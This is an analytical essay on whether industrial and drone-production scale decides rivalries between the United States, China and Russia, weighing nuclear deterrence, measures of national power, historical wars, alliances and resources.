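Russia's published nuclear policy allows a nuclear response to attacks on military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear forces. Analysts at the Atlantic Council thought Ukraine's Spiderweb raid on Russian bombers looked like such an attack, yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Starchak's explanation is that Russia has used its strategic bombers to launch non-nuclear cruise missiles for years, so in practice they have become conventional weapons. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* takes the raid as a sign of a coming crisis. Russia's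 arsenal did fail to protect its bombers, but it exists to prevent the destruction of the Russian state, which Ukraine wasn't threatening.

Bombers are the easiest nuclear weapons to attack with drones, since they are thin-skinned, need long runways and often stand in the open. Russia has moved its bombers since the raid, though most of the Tu-95s now appear to be at Ukrainka, the base that escaped. American bombers are exposed too. In March 2026 waves of 12 to 15 unidentified drones flew over Barksdale, a base for nuclear-capable B-52s in Louisiana, according to *Who Is Spying on America's Nuclear Triad?*

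A drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive would hardly mark the heavy lid of a missile silo, which is built to survive a nuclear explosion some distance away. Missiles on trucks have no such protection and depend on staying hidden. In June 2025, Israeli drones placed inside Iran beforehand disabled missile launchers there, according to War on the Rocks. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves against Israel and only tens in later ones, and treats this as a warning for China's nuclear forces. But Israel also had command of the air, and China is a far larger country to search. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* reports that some Chinese specialists have discussed using drone swarms against mobile launchers, while others think remote bases limit the danger.

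Submarines are vulnerable in port and very hard to reach at sea. Russia has put anti-drone nets at its Pacific submarine base. Fabian Hoffmann, who writes Missile Matters, argues that destroying a docked missile submarine would be far more dangerous than hitting bombers, because Russia relies on submarines and mobile missiles for its second strike. A Russian missile submarine carries 16 missiles with at least four warheads each, so one that was at sea during an attack could still deliver at least 64 warheads.

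Small arsenals have less to spare. An attacker would need to destroy two-thirds of a 300-warhead arsenal to leave only 100 warheads, compared with 94 per cent of Russia's. The Pentagon predicted in 2022 that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would remove most of that weakness.

Even if drones made nuclear forces less safe, the biggest producer would not necessarily gain. Ukraine's Spiderweb attack needed only 117 drones, along with good intelligence and tight secrecy. Erath (2025), in *What Ukraine's Drone Attack Means for Nuclear Deterrence*, stresses that a non-nuclear state did it cheaply. Mass production would help more in a long search for mobile launchers or submarines, because that might take thousands of long-range drones.

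### Which meaning of "decide" survives

The strong claim, that the country with the most machines wins regardless of its rival's other advantages, fails when each side can destroy the other. Smith allowed an exception for nuclear weapons, but the United States, China and Russia all have them, so the exception covers every rivalry the claim is about. The claim would hold only if one country's lead became large enough for it to disarm its rival or block the rival's retaliation.

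The moderate claim, that production is the largest single factor, could still be true of limited wars and limited demands. A war over Taiwan is the most likely case. The weak claim holds up best, though "lose" has to mean something milder. A great power without cheap machines could lose territory it had promised to defend, and its allies might then stop relying on it, but it would not be occupied as Germany and Japan were. The nuclear objection doesn't apply to the economic half of the argument, because nuclear weapons can't stop a rival from growing richer.

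## Industrial scale compared with other sources of national power

Measures of national power differ widely on how the United States and China compare. On one index, China was already well ahead in 2007, while on another it has between a tenth and two-fifths of America's strength today. Much of the difference comes from how heavily each measure weights industry and population.

### Three ways to measure power

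The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). The Correlates of War project, which collects data on past conflicts, publishes it for every year from 1816 to 2022. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* lists six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. For each one, researchers work out a country's share of the world total, and the score is the average of the six shares:

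CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A country with all the world's people, steel, energy use and soldiers would score 1 on the Composite Index of National Capability. The United States set the highest score on record in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*. In 2007, China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142, according to Wikipedia's article on the index.

China's lead has very probably grown since 2007, because its steel output has about doubled while America's has fallen. China now makes more than half of the world's steel and the United States about 4 per cent. A gap of 50 percentage points in one of the index's six components adds about 0.08 to China's lead, which is more than its whole lead in 2007.

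The index counts steel, which matters less to modern weapons than it did in 1945, and leaves out chips, aircraft and software. Two of its other components count people and a third counts soldiers, so it favours populous countries. RAND researchers noted that some broad indicators ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers, yet the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq fought very badly.

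Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, covers software and medicine as well as steel, but the ranking depends on how currencies are converted. At market exchange rates, China's economy is a little under two-thirds the size of America's. Adjusted for China's lower prices, a method known as purchasing power parity, it is 25 to 30 per cent larger than America's, according to Doshi's *Balancing a Bigger China*. The adjusted figure is the better guide to what Beijing can buy at home, such as soldiers' time or Chinese-made drones, while market rates are better for imports.

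Some theorists expect war to become more likely once a rising country has about 80 per cent of the leader's power. *Deficiency of Disparity* points out that the CINC and GDP can give different results on whether a challenger has reached that level. For China, the two versions of GDP also give different results.

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that both kinds of measure exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries. A government has to feed, police and protect its people before it can spend on competing with a rival. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's later book, describes this approach as a balance sheet that subtracts a country's liabilities from its assets. Beckley roughly measures these net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. Over the past 200 years, this measure predicted the outcomes of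 great powers' wars and disputes better than gross measures did.

The rankings clash because China's GDP, adjusted for prices, is larger than America's, but its GDP per person is much lower. If America's GDP is set at 100 and its population at 1, China's GDP is about 128 and its population about 4, so its GDP per person is about 32.

United States: 100 × 100 = 10,000

China: 128 × 32 = 4,096

The United States has the smaller economy but about 2.4 times the net resources. Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, which is the same as dividing GDP squared by population, so a country with four times as many people as another needs an economy twice as large to match it.

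| Measure | China's figure divided by America's |
|---|---|
| Net resources, market exchange rates | 0.1 |
| Net resources, adjusted for prices | 0.4 |
| GDP, market exchange rates | just under 0.65 |
| GDP, adjusted for prices | 1.25–1.3 |
| CINC, 2007 | 1.4 |
| Manufacturing value added, 2023 | 2.1 |
| Steel production | 13 |

Beckley's formula also has a weakness. Suppose that the poorer half of China's people produce 28 of its 128 units of GDP. If China gave up that half, its GDP would fall to 100 and its population from 4 units to 2, but its net resources would rise from 4,096 to 5,000. Losing more than a fifth of its output and half of its people would not make China stronger. The formula is useful because it doesn't treat a large population as strength in itself, but it probably understates China's power, since China's richest provinces contain most of the industry that would build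 its weapons.

Forecasts also differ depending on how they measure power. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) finds that China passes the United States before 2060 in 26 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which measures capabilities differently, had China ahead decades earlier. *Back to Bipolarity* (Lind, 2024) argues that China's rise has already returned the world to two leading powers. On most of these measures, China and the United States are the top two, whichever ranks first.

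### What manufacturing shares leave out

The usual evidence for China's industrial lead is its share of manufacturing value added, meaning the price of the goods its factories sell minus the cost of the materials and parts they buy. UNIDO's *International Yearbook of Industrial Statistics* (2024), from the United Nations' industrial agency, gives these shares of the world total:

| Country | 1995 | 2023 |
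|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 31.8% |
| United States | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Japan | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Germany | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| India | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| South Korea | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Other sources put China's share slightly lower. CSIS's *Measuring China’s Manufacturing Might* gives 28 per cent for the same year, and Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower* gives 29. UNIDO usually values output at the prices of a fixed year, which probably explains much of the gap.

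*Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* (Baldwin, 2025) found that China's share of world manufacturing fell by almost a percentage point between 2020 and 2022, while America's rose by nearly half a point. China's share has probably started to rise again. The value added of its larger manufacturers grew by 6.4 per cent in 2025, and by 9.4 per cent in high-technology manufacturing, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*. World manufacturing grew by 2.8 per cent in 2023.

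Value added measures money rather than the number of weapons a country can supply in a war. Suppose an American firm sells 100 small attack drones at $5,000 each and spends $3,000 per drone on parts. A Chinese firm sells 1,000 drones at $500 each and spends $300 per drone on parts. Both firms have a value added of $200,000, but the Chinese firm has built ten times as many drones.

A country's share of world manufacturing can be a poor guide to how many drones it can build. Russia and Ireland each have 1.3 per cent in UNIDO's table, but Russia builds millions of drones a year. Ireland's share is high because multinational companies make expensive drugs and chips there and record large profits.

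The gap between China and the United States is much wider in physical output than in value added. Doshi reports that China makes three times as many cars, thirteen times as much steel and twenty times as much cement as the United States, and generates twice as much electricity. He told Schneider in *Allied Scale* that China has about 200 times America's total shipbuilding capacity but only three times its capacity for warships. A drydock for container ships could repair a damaged warship, but converting it to build warships would take time.

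Gross output, which includes the cost of parts, gives a result between the two. China made 35 per cent of the world's gross manufacturing output in 2020 and the United States 12 per cent, according to Baldwin's figures, which Geopolitical Economy Report reproduces. This measure counts a drone's motor twice, once when its maker sells it and again in the price of the drone, so it exaggerates the output of countries with long supply chains.

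*Assessing Systemic Strengths and Vulnerabilities of China's Defense Industrial Base* classes 49 per cent of China's manufacturing as dual-use, or able to serve military as well as civilian purposes. UNIDO puts China's share of world manufacturing at 31.8 per cent, so its dual-use industry would account for about 15.6 per cent, slightly more than all American manufacturing. Much of this Chinese industry makes basic metals and general machinery, though, and would need new tools before it could make weapons.

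Measures of output in money, such as value added, reflect how hard goods are to make, which tonnes and unit counts miss. A tonne of jet engines is much harder to make than a tonne of cement. China still imports essential chipmaking equipment, and its airlines depend on Boeing and Airbus, according to CSIS. Physical output is the better guide to a contest in cheap drones, where most parts are ordinary, but value added may be better for one in stealth fighters and the chips that guide missiles.

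### The record of the larger producer

The best-known argument that industry decides great-power rivalries is historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). Kennedy found that over five centuries, the side with the stronger productive base usually won long wars between coalitions. Economies grow at different speeds, and military power tends to follow economic growth after a delay. Kennedy treated this as a tendency and also gave weight to geography, morale and leadership.

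Doshi applies the pattern to Britain, whose share of world manufacturing halved between 1870 and 1910. By then the United States made four or five times as much steel as Britain. But neither country that overtook Britain in this period later defeated it in a war. Germany manufactured slightly more than Britain by 1913 and then lost two world wars to coalitions that included Britain.

Britain won the Opium War of 1839–42 easily, although Kennedy's tables show that in 1830 China made about 30 per cent of the world's manufactures, close to its share today, and Britain made less than 10 per cent. Most Chinese output was cloth and other handmade goods, whereas Britain had steamships and modern guns. Beckley's measure fits this case better than total output does, because China was much poorer per person. Doshi limits the rule to industrialised states of similar productivity, which excludes the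 Opium War.

The First World War shows a similar difference between size and wealth. *The Economics of World War I* (2005), edited by Stephen Broadberry and Mark Harrison, collects studies of the countries that fought. In 1913 Russia's economy was about as large as Germany's, but Russia had more than twice as many people. When Russian factories switched to making weapons, they had little left to sell to farmers, so the farmers kept their grain and the cities went hungry. By Beckley's formula, Russia's net resources were about two-fifths of Germany's, roughly the same as China's compared with America's today. Only the ratios are similar, since China is now an industrial country with a far more productive economy than Russia had in 1913.

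The Second World War is the strongest example of the larger producer winning. According to Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998), the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union built more than 180,000 tanks between 1942 and 1944, while Germany, Italy and Japan built about 40,000. The Allies built roughly 300,000 combat aircraft and the Axis 115,000. The Allied economies were about twice the size of the Axis economies in 1942 and three times the size in 1944. The Allied advantage in tanks was even larger, partly because Japan concentrated on ships and aircraft.

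Economic size alone doesn't explain the production figures. In 1942 Germany occupied much of the Soviet Union's best farmland and industry, and the Soviet economy was about two-thirds the size of Germany's. The Soviet Union still built far more tanks and combat aircraft than Germany did. Harrison attributes this to the Soviet government putting more than half of the country's output into the war and making a few standard designs in very large numbers. Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger* (1980) found more generally that predicting who will win a war requires measuring how well a government can mobilise its resources, as well as how many it has.

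The Allies also had to survive long enough to use their factories. Germany conquered France in six weeks and came close to Moscow in 1941, before American production had much effect. So Harrison's figures support the claim about production most strongly for wars that last several years.

### Destroying weapons before they fight

The historian Phillips O'Brien accepts that production mattered but disputes how the Allies defeated Germany and Japan. His *How the War Was Won* (2015) argues that great land battles destroyed only a small part of what the two countries made. Germany replaced the tanks it lost at Kursk in July 1943 with a few weeks' output. Tanks made up less than a tenth of German war production, and aircraft around two-fifths.

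By O'Brien's account, Allied air and sea power did most of the damage before Axis weapons reached the front. Bombers hit factories, railways and fuel plants. American submarines sank the ships that carried oil and ore to Japan. The Axis also lost many aircraft on training and delivery flights because fuel shortages had left pilots poorly trained.

Finished output can be a misleading measure of national power. Germany built nearly 40,000 aircraft in 1944, more than twice as many as in 1942, but lost control of its own airspace that year.

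A short calculation gives the size of the task for a smaller producer. If a country builds n times as many weapons as its rival, the rival has to stop a fraction

1 − 1/n

of them from arriving, and lose none of its own on the way, to face equal numbers. When n is 2.1, the ratio of Chinese to American manufacturing value added, the fraction is 52 per cent. If n is 60, the ratio between one estimate of China's early wartime drone output and the Pentagon's estimate of America's, it is more than 98 per cent.

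Drone workshops are also harder to bomb than aircraft factories were, because an attacker can't find thousands of small sites. Plants that make magnets or battery cells are larger and fewer, and ports are easier still to find. By O'Brien's argument, the advantage therefore goes to a country that can cut off its enemy's supplies and protect its own. Against China, the United States would have to do this without bombing so much of the mainland that it risked nuclear war.

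### Larger producers that lost

The United States had a far larger economy than North Vietnam and dropped more bombs on Indochina than the Allies dropped in all of the Second World War. It withdrew its troops in 1973, and the North won two years later. The Soviet Union and China sent most of North Vietnam's heavy weapons, so the North did not depend on its own factories. American forces attacked the supply routes, but bombing Soviet or Chinese factories would have meant a much larger war. Ukraine has similarly fought with weapons from the West and parts from China.

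Afghanistan is a clearer exception. The Taliban had almost no industry and outlasted the world's richest country between 2001 and 2021. The mujahideen, who drove out the Soviet army in the 1980s, had the advantage of American missiles. In both wars the larger power could have gone on fighting, but its leaders no longer thought the war was worth continuing.

Although neither war was between great powers, both are relevant to Taiwan because the United States would again be fighting far from home for something that mattered less to it than to its opponent. China might have the same problem if it landed and faced years of resistance.

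The Cold War is a better test because both sides were major industrial powers. By 1980 the Soviet Union made almost 50 per cent more steel than the United States and had far more tanks. The CINC ranked it above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s. But its economy was perhaps half the size of America's, and by common estimates it spent around 15 per cent of its output on its armed forces, at least twice the American share. It still had its tank fleet when it broke up in 1991.

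A forecaster comparing steel and tanks would have expected the Soviet Union to win the Cold War, while one comparing GDP would have correctly picked the United States. Kennedy, writing four years before the Soviet collapse, discussed Soviet economic weakness but worried more about American overstretch. He also expected Japan to keep rising, but its growth stalled soon afterwards.

Unlike the Soviet Union, which made poor consumer goods that few foreigners wanted, China was the largest exporter in nearly 60 per cent of product categories in 2024, according to Oxford Economics' *China up the value chain and deeper into export markets* (2026). Doshi concedes that China has heavy debts, a shrinking population and stalled productivity, but argues that it can become more formidable even as its economy slows. Even so, the Soviet case shows that a country can lose a rivalry without losing a battle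 or running short of weapons.

### How widely technology spreads

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, most widely through its economy. He thinks most accounts of rising powers mistakenly focus on which country dominates the newest industry. Spreading a technology through an economy takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

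One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemicals, the glamorous new industry. But the United States became the richest economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many trades, from sewing machines to bicycles, and by training mechanical engineers to use them. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American firms used computers in more kinds of business.

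If Ding is right, a lead in drones alone would do little for China's long-run position. Batteries, motors and robots are different because many industries use them. The number of robots in a country's factories is also one measure of how far a technology has spread. The International Federation of Robotics' older figures show China ahead of the United States in robots per factory worker. Its newer figures, which count far more Chinese workers, show China behind but catching up. Ding has also found that China ranks much lower in using new technology than in inventing it.

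The spread of technology multiplies the value of manufacturing, and it can also make a country richer without more manufacturing. Manufacturing accounts for just over 10 per cent of American value added, by Voronoi's figure, and 27 per cent of China's. A technology that made the rest of the American economy 10 per cent more productive would add about 9 per cent to GDP, nearly as much as the whole manufacturing sector. The lead in AI may give the United States such a gain, but the country would still have to turn the extra income into motors and magnets.

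### Allies' factories

Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, and Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, propose a more direct answer to China's size. They warn in a 2025 essay that if the United States acts alone, "the contest for the next century will be China's to lose" (quoted in Foreign Affairs, 2025). They want the United States and its partners to pool their industry, technology and armed forces, an approach they call allied scale, whereas earlier American alliances mostly offered protection in exchange for bases.

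Doshi's partners are the European Union, Britain, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Australia and New Zealand. Together with the United States, they have more than twice China's GDP after adjusting for prices, spend more than twice as much on defence and do about half of the world's manufacturing, while China does a third.

In UNIDO's table, China has 31.8 per cent of world manufacturing output and the United States has 15.0 per cent. US partners among the top 20 manufacturers have another 29.3 per cent, which brings the combined share to 44.3 per cent, and smaller European countries would bring it closer to half. By this rough measure, the United States would need to be able to count on 57 per cent of what its top-20 partners make to match China's output.

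Few of them are certain to join a war over Taiwan. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have 26.0 per cent, less than China, and Taiwan's factories would be under blockade or attack. Adding Germany raises the total to 30.6 per cent, and Britain raises it to 32.5. To match China, a coalition in Asia therefore needs European industry, even if no European country sends troops.

Much allied output also depends on Chinese parts. A European drone with Chinese motors counts towards Europe's manufacturing share, but Europe couldn't build it if China stopped shipping the motors. The share of advanced industries held by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 64 per cent in 2012 to 58 per cent in 2022, according to ITIF's *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026).

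Joint production can still do things that a larger American budget can't. Japanese and South Korean shipyards are two to three times as productive as American ones, by Doshi's estimate, and could build or repair ships for the US Navy. Lend-Lease is a precedent from the Second World War. Harrison estimates that foreign supplies, mostly American, added about a tenth to Soviet resources in 1943 and 1944. Lend-Lease trucks and aluminium also let Soviet factories concentrate on tanks and aircraft.

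Politics is the main obstacle. President Trump has raised tariffs on allies, threatened to take territory from a NATO member and suggested withdrawing troops from Germany. Doshi notes that alliances have recovered from earlier quarrels, including those over the Vietnam and Iraq wars, but admits that rebuilding trust will take time. Speaking at Stanford University, Doshi called the combined advantage "entirely theoretical", according to Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*.

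Of the other sources of national power, alliances come closest to replacing domestic manufacturing. They are a way to counter China's industrial lead, but industry still matters because they rely on allies' factories. The larger coalition also has to act together, whereas one government directs China's factories.

### Money, energy and minerals

Financial strength has sometimes mattered more than size. Kennedy describes how eighteenth-century Britain, with a much smaller population than France, paid for fleets and foreign armies because it could borrow more cheaply. America's deep capital markets and the world's demand for dollars give it a similar advantage today.

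A government can buy weapons on credit only if factories at home or in a country willing to sell can make and deliver them. In the First World War Britain bought shells and food from the United States, though by early 1917 it had almost run out of means to pay. In a war with China, the United States would have good credit but could struggle to buy more magnets, because China makes most of them. Credit helps most in the years before a war, when it can pay for stockpiles and new plants.

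Factories depend on energy and raw materials. Germany's aircraft were of little use in 1944 because it was short of fuel. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, but it imports about 70 per cent of its oil, much of it by sea, while the United States produces more oil and gas than it uses. An American blockade would hurt China, though less each year as its cars and lorries switch to batteries.

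China has the advantage in minerals. Of 37 minerals that matter for defence, production of 18 is concentrated in China, 14 in countries with close ties to it, and only five in the United States, Australia and Canada, according to *Assessing Systemic Strengths and Vulnerabilities of China’s Defense Industrial Base*. Controlling a mineral doesn't by itself win a contest in production, but lacking one can stop a factory that has everything else it needs.

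### People and military skill

Machines need people who can design, repair and use them. By 1944 Japan was building more aircraft than ever, but it had lost most of its experienced pilots and lacked the fuel to train good replacements. In one battle that June, American fighters shot down hundreds of Japanese aircraft and lost a few dozen. Software that flies drones may ease the shortage of pilots but increase the need for programmers and technicians. Skilled people make machines more effective, and a country that stops making something also stops training people to make it.

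Beckley's earlier research, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), compared explanations of why some armies fight better than others. Military spending alone explained little, because a poor country can spend heavily and still lack good equipment and educated officers. Among countries with equal GDP per person, democracy and Western culture also explained little, and democracy seemed to make countries weaker. Beckley treats Vietnam as an exception. These findings favour the United States, whose income per person is about three times China's even after adjusting for prices. They also suggest that some apparent military skill results from economic development, which in most countries has come with industry.

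Better organisation can make up for lower production for a while. When Germany attacked in May 1940, France and Britain had at least as many tanks, and many French ones had thicker armour and bigger guns. Germany grouped its tanks together, gave them radios and moved faster than French commanders could respond. This won the campaign in the west, but Germany could not keep winning once its enemies had learned the same methods and built several times as many machines.

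China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, and did badly. The United States has fought often since then, mostly against weaker enemies who couldn't threaten its supply lines. Neither country's generals have commanded forces against an equal, and neither country has tried to replace thousands of drones a day while under attack.
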